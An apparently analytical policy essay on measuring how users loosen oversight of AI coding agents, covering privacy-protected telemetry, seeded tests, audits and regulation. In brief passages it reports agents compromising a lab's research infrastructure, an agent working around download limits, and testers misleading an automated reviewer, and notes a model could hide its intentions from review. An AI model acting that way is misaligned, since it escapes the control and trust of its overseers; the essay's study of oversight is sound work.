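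Small groups become unmeasurable mainly because the measurements are released repeatedly. If 25% of users choose bypass mode, the share in a random group of 50 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about six points, which is more than the privacy noise in a single release. Methods that accept a tiny δ can roughly halve the weekly noise, but that is still far too much noise for a group of 50. The total epsilon also keeps growing after the first year. If the analyst uses an epsilon of 1 every year, someone who stays for five years has a total of 5, which allows their data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148.

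The analyst must also choose whether to protect each conversation or each person. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini at a total epsilon of at most 0.04. This limit is very strict, but it applies to each conversation separately, so for someone with 25 conversations in the data, the combined limit is 1. A drift index follows people, so it should protect everything one person contributes. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can do this.

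Privacy protection removes much more information from written summaries than from simple counts. Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, captured 72% of the topics in the ordinary summaries at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strictest. Yet even at the strictest setting, a model comparing summaries of the same conversations chose the private version 64% of the time. A reader could find the results convincing without noticing how many topics were missing.

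Cohen and colleagues found that their method, which builds topics from common keywords, works better under strict privacy. At the strictest settings, no keywords remain and the model suggests topics from its general knowledge. An analyst could then receive a plausible list of risky agent uses that contained nothing from the data. Liu and colleagues describe handling continuously arriving conversations as an open problem, and a monthly index would have to do this.

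### Whose data are missing

Customers with sensitive work can arrange for the provider to store very little. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, approved Enterprise customers can have Claude Code prompts and responses deleted once the response arrives, except where Anthropic needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so it could count flagged sessions but often couldn't re-examine them.

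The provider may also be unable to access stored data. Anthropic requires customers to turn on retention for certain "covered models", but when customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the data stay with Amazon. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Amazon, not Anthropic, as the data processor for Bedrock.

Individual users can switch off Claude Code's telemetry. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* says the telemetry covers speed, reliability and usage patterns, but not code or file paths. An employer's own log export is separate from this telemetry. OpenAI's compliance platform provides Codex activity logs only to customers on Enterprise and Edu plans.

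Drift can go undetected when users opt out of telemetry. In a hypothetical example, 25% of users with telemetry on and 60% of users with it off choose bypass mode. If the share of users with telemetry off grows from 10% to 20%, the true rate rises from 28.5% to 32%, while the measured rate stays at 25%. A company that also runs the model still receives requests from users with telemetry off, so it can at least publish the share of active accounts that send no telemetry.

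Content studies leave out even more people. For the outside study of Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic sampled only users on individual plans who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. That sample probably underrepresents developers working on their employers' live systems. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic also left out sessions run through other companies' editors, partly because it doesn't see them from start to finish. Someone who runs both an open-source agent and its model on their own computer may send no data to any provider.

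Missing data can also make oversight look worse than it is, because Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. If a bank's agent prepares payments without asking for permission, but an employee approves each one in the bank's software, the agent's logs won't include those approvals.

### European limits on reuse and monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information that someone could link to a person, even if a company has replaced the person's name with a random number. Anthropic assesses its published research data against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national regulators. Under these guidelines, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer something specific about them. A single percentage for a large group could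 pass all three tests, but a monthly history of one user's settings could easily fail the first, because few people change the same settings in the same months.

The GDPR also restricts the reuse of data collected for another purpose, such as fixing crashes. It treats statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if the company adds safeguards, but its explanatory text says that nobody should use such statistics to support decisions about a particular person. A company might publish a drift rate on this basis, but it would need a separate justification to warn a developer that her score had risen.

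The EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Claude Code has to read the allow-rules to know which commands to run, but sending a summary of those rules to Anthropic for safety statistics is a different purpose and would probably need consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exceptions for some uses, including a service measuring its own audience.

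Employers can rarely rely on employees' consent to monitoring, because regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse. An employer usually has to show that it has a legitimate interest in the monitoring and that a less intrusive method wouldn't be enough. It also has to tell staff what it collects. National law can add conditions. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, must agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way, so exporting approval logs would very likely require the council's agreement.

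In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle, although staff could have been in meetings or on the phone. Decision times have a similar weakness, since a developer reading a long command may not touch the keyboard either.

### Whether measuring attention is surveillance

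Some workers will object to measuring attention even where the law permits it. A record of how many seconds someone spends on each prompt also shows how fast they work, and a manager who receives it for safety could use it in a pay review. GitKraken already uses agent logs to score developers and encourage heavier use. Tamkin and colleagues accept that people may find even Clio invasive.

Individual monitoring can also distort the measurement. A developer who knows that two-second approvals count against her can wait ten seconds and still not read the command, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel to satisfy the car's attention checks.

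This objection is convincing for decision times, gaze tracking and individual test scores. It is weaker for permission settings, which mainly describe what the agent can do. An employer loses little by not collecting individual decision times, because seeded tests reported for a whole department give better evidence of attention. The employer should delete individual test results once it has added them up.

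### The least data that would support the indicator

An agent could calculate most of the index on the user's computer. Each month it would need:

- the share of working time in which it could take each of the six actions in the exposure table with no check, and the share with only automated review
- the previous month's figures, to determine whether the user had loosened control, tightened it or stayed the same
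- the user's sign-up month, plan and software version

It would then send the direction of change and whether it could take any action weighted 7 or above without a check, along with the sign-up month, plan and version. The company doesn't need the user's prompts, commands, file names or the text of her allow-rules. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that could add up these answers inside secure hardware. The company operating it would see only totals with noise already added.

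Quarterly publication would be enough to show a lasting trend. Each user falls into only one of the three categories of change, so the three counts use the privacy budget as a single release. Publishing the share of users exposed to severe actions as well makes two releases a quarter, or eight a year. With a yearly epsilon of 1, the noise would be about 1.1 percentage points for 1,000 users and 0.11 for 10,000. Breaking the results down, for example by plan, would increase the noise in each share because the groups would be smaller.

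For an employer with 200 developers, the noise would be nearly six points. Such an employer would do better to calculate exact totals internally, restrict who can see them, and not publish them by team.

The indicator also needs the number of seeded prompts shown and the number caught, to cover oversight as well as drift. Each release should report how many users left, opted out of telemetry or had no data retention.

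Only the test against harm requires session content, and people don't have to read everyone's sessions to run it. The matched study described earlier needs about 500 sessions, although software would have to screen far more to find them. If the analyst compares March's settings with harm in May and allows 90 days for that harm to surface, the company has to keep each user's linked settings for about five months. It could then delete those records and keep only the totals.

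## How AI developers and employers could act on the data

A drift index is useful only if its readers can act on it. In a company that uses agents, the security team is best placed to read it, because it can change settings for everyone and has little say over pay. Line managers need only department totals. A manager whose bonus depends on output may welcome the loosening that the security team wants to stop.

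The agent's developer can make changes that employers can't, such as rewriting a permission prompt. Users mainly need a list of the permissions they have granted, with those unused for months at the top.

OpenAI's security staff already use Codex logs to investigate single events. When an alert flags something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the user's request, the approvals and the results, then passes its analysis to the staff, according to OpenAI. Such an alert might never go off if hundreds of developers slowly gave their agents more autonomy.

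### Matching the response to the problem

| Response | Problem it suits | Main weakness | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more informative prompts | People approve without reading | People may still approve the dangerous ones | Maker; employer in part |
| Permissions that expire | Old allow-rules pile up | Renewal can become another habitual click | Maker |
| Sandboxing | Agents can reach too much | Someone has to configure it for each new tool | Maker and employer |
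| Automated review | People catch little, and the work is routine | It makes mistakes, and attackers can mislead it | Maker; employer can require it |
| Limits set by administrators | A few settings cause most of the exposure | Users find other ways to avoid prompts | Employer |
| Extra human review | The agent can do things nobody can undo | It is slow, so it must stay rare | Employer |

Approval prompts are easiest to cut for commands that only read data. OpenAI, for example, lets its staff's agents view code changes on GitHub without approval, while other rules block specific dangerous commands or require approval. The remaining prompts should describe a command's effects, such as "Delete 2,300 files, 40 of them without a backup", because users often can't judge those effects from the command alone. But cutting the number of prompts isn't enough, since Yan's participants approved most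 of the unrequested actions they saw even when they had only about 11 prompts to answer.

Codex users can approve a type of action for one session, after which the permission ends. Longer permissions could expire after, say, 60 days without use. This would cause users almost no inconvenience, whereas a fixed expiry date would make them repeatedly renew rules they rely on every day. However, expiry after disuse would leave a user's broadest rules in place if she uses them often.

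Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. OpenAI reduces the work by letting Codex reach expected websites, blocking some others and asking about unfamiliar ones. A sandbox offers little protection once the agent can reach a service and has a credential that lets it delete data there.

Automated review suits routine work that people have stopped checking, but it shouldn't be the last defence for a production database. In OpenAI's internal traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox. However, Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands. It also doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless.

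Administrators can remove a dangerous setting. In the configuration OpenAI published, staff can choose only sandboxed modes and can't override the restriction. Users who lose full access may write broader allow-rules instead, so administrators should count broad rules before and after any ban.

Human attention is best saved for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the actions in its API sample irreversible. If a coding agent had the same share, asking only about those would produce 8 prompts per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 in Kiro. Even then, an ordinary prompt may not prevent a mistake. Alexey Grigorev saw the command that deleted his course database and agreed with it. A colleague who hadn't spent the evening on the same problem might have objected. Keeping deleted data recoverable for a week is better still, because the data can be restored even if both people wrongly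 agree to the deletion.

### How to set a trigger

With enough data, an analyst can detect changes too small to matter. The standard error of a measurement is the typical amount by which chance alone moves it. Suppose a maker records ten million independent sessions a month, and a quarter of them start in bypass mode. A rise from 25% to 25.06% would exceed three standard errors but would barely change anyone's risk. A trigger should therefore require both that the change is big enough to matter and that chance is an unlikely explanation.

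Seeded tests have far smaller samples. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The standard error is:

√(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 1.06 percentage points

Three standard errors are about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a true catch rate of roughly 10.4% to 16.8%. A fall between two such tests would have to be more than about 4.5 points to exceed three standard errors, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both.

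An employer that checks eight signals every month makes 96 comparisons a year. Under the usual 5% rule, chance would cause about five false alarms a year. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce that to about one every four years.

To decide what size of change matters, the employer can count the dangerous commands that developers miss. If developers catch 80 out of 100, a fall to 70 raises the number missed from 20 to 30, or by 50%. If they catch only 13.6%, a fall to zero raises the number missed by only 16%. An alarm that responds only to large increases in missed commands would therefore never sound in a company where oversight had already almost disappeared. The employer also needs a minimum acceptable catch rate, so that a low rate can trigger a response at the first measurement.

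### Reading three measures together

Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each has different weaknesses. For this indicator, the most useful combination is permissions, seeded-test results and near misses. The near-miss column counts only dangerous actions that ran, because the number of blocked actions also rises when the reviewer improves.

| Permissions | Catch rate | Near misses that ran | Likely explanation | First response |
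|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Steady and high | Steady | People supervise differently | Keep measuring |
| Looser | Falling | Steady | Protection is weakening, but luck or better models have prevented harm | Reduce what agents can damage |
| Unchanged | Falling | Steady | Approval fatigue | Fewer prompts, or automated review |
| Unchanged | Steady | Rising | The agent or the work has changed | Check recent updates and add review of irreversible actions |
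| Looser | Falling | Rising | Oversight erosion | Restrict permissions now |

For example, an employer with 200 developers could decide, before looking at any data, to investigate if one trigger is crossed, change settings within a month if two are crossed, and change them immediately if any serious harm occurs.

| Measure | Trigger | First quarter | Second quarter | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
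| Developers whose agents can take an action weighted 7 or above without a check | Up 10 points | 18% | 31% | Yes |
| Catch rate in seeded tests | Down 10 points and beyond three standard errors, or below 50% | 62% of 540 | 49% of 480 | Yes |
| Near misses that ran, per 1,000 sessions | Up by half and beyond three standard errors | 2.0 | 2.3 | No |

The first measure covers every developer, so it has no sampling error. The catch rate fell by 13 points, which is more than three standard errors (9.3 points). Near misses rose from 120 to 138 in about 60,000 sessions per quarter, which could easily be chance. The number of planted prompts also fell, because 20 developers had moved to bypass mode and no longer saw any. The catch rate therefore doesn't measure how well those 20 now supervise their agents.

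The security team finds 26 newly exposed developers. Twenty switched to bypass mode on laptops holding a credential that can delete production data. The other six saved an allow-rule broad enough to let the agent use the same credential.

The team first replaces the credential with one that can't delete anything. This removes most of the danger without changing how anyone works. Production deletions now go through a separate process in which a second person approves them.

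The employer then tests the automated reviewer on the same planted commands, and it catches 85%. Moving developers from manual approval to automated review would cut missed commands from 51 in 100 to 15. On these figures, the switch would already have been worthwhile in the first quarter, when people caught 62%, so the employer should have tested the reviewer before the alarm.

The team keeps bypass mode available because near misses haven't clearly risen and a ban could push people towards broader rules that are harder to count. The team first introduces automated review in a randomly chosen half of the teams, which is practical because administrators can give different teams different settings. At the current rate, each half would have about 69 near misses next quarter, enough to detect a 50% fall but not a 10% fall.

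### Research staff at AI companies

AI companies also use agents to build their next models, and this use needs its own indicator. A flaw that goes unnoticed can end up in a trained model, where it may be hard to detect and remove. The danger also begins before the company releases anything, so a check at release would come too late.

Four of the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues are especially relevant.

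| Metric | What the company records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Whether agents may change production code, start training runs, deploy models or open sensitive systems, and what human review each action needs | Staff may grant exceptions easily or approve without looking; the list ignores how reliable the agent is |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey at each major decision, such as launching a training run: did AI propose the options, did people adopt its advice largely unchanged, and who checked it? | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
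| Time spent on oversight | Software that sorts on-screen activity and measures the time people spend reviewing AI output | Time doesn't show mental effort, and staff may object to the tracking |
| Retrospectives on missed defects | For a sample of AI output: who reviewed it, what defects emerged, how serious they were and when someone found them | Companies may define "defect" and "review" differently; checks designed for human mistakes may miss AI ones |

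Like the permission list, the survey mostly shows how much oversight the work needs, while the time records show how much oversight people attempt. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects rose together. They also warn that many of these metrics are lagging indicators and that companies might misreport them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. At the new ratio, a researcher who only reviewed agent work could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of it.

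People still intervene often in hard tasks. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents need steering, and says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But the figure would include interventions in which a researcher typed "that failed, try again" without understanding the code.

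Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. As of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who cite that figure in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that someone can approve a result without understanding it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which means that people are still reviewing code but also gives the company a strong reason to review less.

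Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company has proposed a level at which these metrics would trigger limits. Both do restrict work for other reasons. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was responding to harm that had already happened, not to a warning that oversight was weakening.

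In August, OpenAI added restrictions to its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that limits one risky use of agents should likewise check where the work moves.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on how well staff understand their own research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and study it without telling the staff responsible. They call those staff at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff must explain the design, the code's behaviour, the decisions they made and the results. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

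At least one person has to understand each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field often can't. If the team doesn't meet this requirement, the company must pause any release, internal or external, of systems that depend on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything, and the unit must roll back affected releases.

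If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, the same 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. A quarter with no failed audits would therefore rule out widespread ignorance but not a few badly understood projects. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also choose some projects based on warning signs, such as falling review activity.

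They looked for such signs in public code from 224 organisations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but giving each line less attention. Longer, more routine code could also need fewer comments per line, so the fall doesn't prove that more defects get through.

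Staff could cram before an audit, but the short notice limits this, and auditors can ask for records showing that someone understood the work when they approved it. Audits could also make researchers scapegoats for a workload their managers imposed. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore bar audits from affecting performance reviews and make executives responsible for fixing the problems found.

A more basic objection is that human understanding may no longer be the best safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is adequate for AI research. Their reply is persuasive for now, because spotting an obviously destructive command is much easier than noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing. But they haven't shown that understanding prevents defects either.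 A company could test this by comparing later defects in projects that passed with those in projects that failed.

Nobody has yet tried these audits. The proposed pilot would run 22 of them over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Most employers couldn't spare that much time, but they could apply the central idea to developers in bypass mode, whom ordinary seeded tests can't reach. Each week, an employer could ask one of these developers to explain what the agent changed and what it could have damaged, which would take half an hour.

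### Conflicts of interest and distorted targets

The companies that profit from looser control also decide which figures to publish and how to define them. This conflict of interest remains even when the figures are unflattering. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software vendor Unless, treats the 13.6% catch rate as especially credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make human review look bad. The figure may well be right, but it helped Anthropic argue for automated review, which lets its agent work with fewer stops.

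Companies publish some cases of misbehaviour by their agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around limits on what it could download, with minimal real-world effects. Such cases are useful for designing seeded tests, but readers can't calculate a rate from them without also knowing how many sessions the company searched.

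Outside reviewers help, but their access depends on the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The agreement let METR tell readers about the redactions. According to an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication but removed nothing from it. METR accepts no payment for such work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown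 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

A developer could reduce its conflict of interest by having people outside the product team set the definitions and triggers before anyone sees the data. Employers can also calculate the index from their own logs and compare it with the developer's figures, though they aren't neutral either, since they bought the agents to get more work done.

Even an accurate measure can become misleading once people have a reason to improve it. If an employer tells teams to keep bypass mode below 10% of sessions, developers can return to manual approval and save a rule that allows any shell command. Bypass use then falls, but the agents can still do almost everything they could before. A target for near misses encourages teams to report fewer of them, and a target for the catch rate rewards people who refuse every unusual command.

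The exposure score resists the first trick because it counts everything an agent can do, whichever setting allows it. Comparing how often people refuse dangerous and safe commands reveals who refuses everything. The security team should count near misses itself, using one fixed reviewing model, and nobody's bonus should depend on the total. The team should also keep one measure that isn't part of any target, such as the results of a yearly exercise with a scripted agent. If the targeted figures improve but the exercise results don't, people have probably learned to satisfy the indicator.

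## What regulators could ask for

Only the companies that make agents can track the permissions users grant across thousands of employers, and these companies now choose which figures to release and when. Regulators could change that, but current laws mostly require companies to describe their safeguards and report individual incidents, neither of which shows whether users are loosening their control over agents.

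### What existing law reaches

| Law or body | Applies from | What it produces | Data on autonomy drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | Evidence about a system's design | No |
| EU AI Act, monitoring by employers | Same dates | Logs and incident reports | Only if the logs record permissions |
| EU AI Act, monitoring after sale | Same dates, in practice | Makers' data on systems in use | Yes, if regulators ask for it |
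| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Answers to requests, model evaluations | Case by case |
| California's frontier AI law | 1 January 2026 | Safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports | Mostly incidents |
| New York's frontier AI law | 1 January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports | Mostly incidents |
| UK and US government institutes | No legal duty on companies | Research | Some, from public sources |

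The AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or border control, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier, on 27 July, and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

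The current wording of the oversight duty, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match each system's level of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. For example, a maker can warn users about careless approval but can't relax the deadlines that encourage it.

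The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is just long enough for the test against harm described earlier, which needs about five months of settings. But the article doesn't require the logs to include permission settings, and employers don't have to send the logs to anyone routinely.

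The most promising basis for a request is the duty on makers to monitor their systems after sale. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires makers to systematically collect data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A regulator could therefore argue that a maker needs to know whether users have stopped reading approval prompts. The maker could reply that Article 14 requires it to design the system so that people can oversee it, not to prove that they do.

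The omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Adding a drift measure and a seeded test to that template would be the simplest way to get such data under existing law, although makers could decline to use the template.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can already request any information it needs to assess whether a company that provides general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude Code and Codex, is meeting its obligations. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks. If a company's assessment assumed that users would stop a misbehaving agent, the Commission could ask for evidence, including trends in permissions and the results of seeded tests. Fines can reach €15 million or 3%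 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Such requests would be occasional, and the answers would cover one company at a time. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It also has few people for the job. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 145 staff in mid-2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

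The omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built by the developer of their underlying model. These would include Claude Code and Codex. The office can demand information and inspect premises, but only to enforce duties in the Act, and few of those duties apply to an ordinary coding agent.

California's law covers developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (Chan and colleagues quote this clause). They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular series on oversight, but the law does not require them to include figures.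 Incident reports are rarer because the law defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that erased a company's production database would not normally qualify.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither law requires companies to count permissions. Bodkin and colleagues point out that American banking regulators, who have long required banks to check their statistical models, left agents out of the 2026 revision of their guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly.

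Government institutes can measure trends but can't compel companies to supply data. The UK AI Security Institute's count of public agent tools showed what agents could reach, but not what users let them do without approval. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of monitoring deployed systems. The report includes human factors as a category of monitoring, so a drift measure would fit the center's work, but it contains no usage data.

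### How airlines share flight data

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. Crashes are too rare to show whether flying is becoming more dangerous, and airlines feared that records of smaller lapses would lead to punishment.

Airliners record their speed, height and control movements throughout each flight. Under the Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme, software searches these records for events such as an approach that is too fast or too steep, even if the plane lands safely. The programme is voluntary in the United States, and participating airlines give the Federal Aviation Administration combined data. Federal rules bar the agency from using this data to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Inside the airline, usually only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can link an event to a crew and ask what happened.

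Airlines also pool their data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system, which the nonprofit MITRE has run for the FAA. Analysts remove the identities of airlines and crews before studying the combined records. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry's, but not with a named competitor's.

A similar system for agents could work as follows:

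- Makers would send a neutral body quarterly totals, not users' prompts or commands.
- The neutral body would see each maker's figures. Regulators and the public would see industry totals, and each maker would see how it compared with them.
- Regulators could not fine a company for honestly reporting a bad trend. They could still punish false reports, failure to report, and harm that breaks another law.

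The protection should cover the reported data but not the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a company could report a dangerous default setting and then claim immunity for the damage it caused.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a steep approach means much the same at every airline, while a permission prompt means different things in different products. There are also far fewer large agent makers than airlines, so it is harder to hide one company's figures by combining them with others. If two makers of equal size report and the published average is 30%, a maker whose own figure is 20% can work out that its rival's is 40%. The neutral body should publish a combined figure only when several makers contribute and none dominates. Until then, only regulators should see it.

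Data can be protected even when collecting it is mandatory. European rules require airlines to monitor flight data on their larger aircraft, and the programmes must be non-punitive. A legislature could require makers of agents to report data while restricting how regulators use it.

### Four ways to use the data

| Use | Who sees the figures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Everyone | It needs no new law | The company picks the figures and the timing |
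| Confidential reports, combined across the industry | A neutral body or regulator; others see totals | Companies can report bad trends with less commercial risk | The public can't tell which product has the problem |
| Access for auditors | Auditors; others see their conclusions | Someone checks the figures against the records | It is slow and expensive |
| Mandatory thresholds | The regulator | A bad result leads to action | Nobody knows which level is safe |

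Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest reporting on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. They don't suggest reporting permission lists, but they rate those lists as moderately to highly sensitive, the same as subversion attempts, and say that high-level summaries would be less sensitive. Combined totals on user permissions would reveal even less, so it seems reasonable to report them too.

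Confidential reports still need checking. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results. An auditor could recalculate the figures from the stored settings of 1,000 randomly chosen users. If a maker reported that 18% of its users had dangerous permissions and the auditor found 25%, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points.

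How much access auditors need depends on what they are checking. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for four levels of assurance. From the second level upward, auditors work with a company for months and can interview its staff. An audit of drift figures could be much narrower. It would need the settings records, the code that totals them, and a list of product changes, but not access to the model.

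A law on agent audits could copy EU rules for evaluating models, although those rules don't apply to usage records. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators as much access as a company's own employees have. The European Commission can also order the company to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months.

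Thresholds have the weakest evidence behind them, since no study has shown that a given amount of drift predicts a given amount of harm. Bodkin and colleagues argue in favor of thresholds that, without a trigger, people don't know when to act on a metric. But they also cite a survey in which AI researchers doubted that anyone could define good limits for automated AI research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

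Regulators could more easily defend a threshold that triggers an explanation than one that triggers a fine. For example, if the share of users with dangerous permissions rose by ten percentage points in a year, the agent's maker would have to run a new seeded test and explain the result to the regulator. A false alarm would then take up some staff time, whereas a mistaken ban could push users towards agents that nobody monitors.

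### A minimal reporting form

Each quarter, a maker could complete the form below. The form uses the exposure weights described earlier, where an action rated 7 or above can cause damage such as deleting production data. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | What the maker reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Product, versions and plans; number of active users; share who send no settings data | 120,000 users; 15% send none |
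| Exposure | Share of reporting users whose agent can take an action weighted 7 or above with no check, and share with only automated review | 21%; 34% |
| Change among the same users | Of people active both this quarter and last, the shares who loosened control, tightened it or did neither, leaving out changes made by the product | 14%; 6%; 80% |
| New users | Share whose agent can take such an action with no check in their first month | 17% |
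| Seeded test | Dangerous prompts refused early and late in a session; unusual but safe prompts refused; share of users who see no prompts | 40% of 1,000; 22% of 1,000; 7% of 2,000; 12% |
| Dangerous actions that ran | Number found by one fixed reviewing model, and number of sessions searched | 95 in 50,000 |
| Changed defaults | Date, versions and share of users affected | Automated review from 12 May; 60% |
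| Changed definitions | Anything that alters a count, with one quarter's figures under both the old and new definitions | None |

Everyone has to use the same definitions. An active user is someone whose agent took at least one action during the quarter. A session counts as one piece of work even if the agent starts other agents to help. A check counts only if a person or a second model could have stopped the action before it ran, so reviewing code the next morning doesn't count.

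The coverage line shows regulators how much missing data could change the other figures. In the example, 102,000 users send settings data, and 21% of them, or 21,420, have agents that can do serious damage with no check. The true share among all 120,000 users could be anywhere from about 18%, if none of the other 18,000 have such agents, to about 33%, if all of them do.

The notice of changed defaults lets regulators separate the maker's decisions from users' choices. In the example, the switch to automated review on 12 May doesn't count towards the 14% who loosened control, but it adds to the 34% whose agents face only automated review.

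The form omits approval rates and the share of actions that trigger a prompt because products ask for approval under different conditions. What an agent can do without a check is easier to compare across products, but regulators should mainly compare each product with its own past.

The seeded test also needs a common version, with the same dangerous prompts for every product. Otherwise, one maker could choose obvious commands and another subtle ones. An independent laboratory could give the common prompts to 1,000 paid testers per product. With catch rates near 15%, that would be enough to detect differences of more than about three points between products. But paid testers can't show whether a product's real users are becoming less careful, so makers would also need to test their own users.

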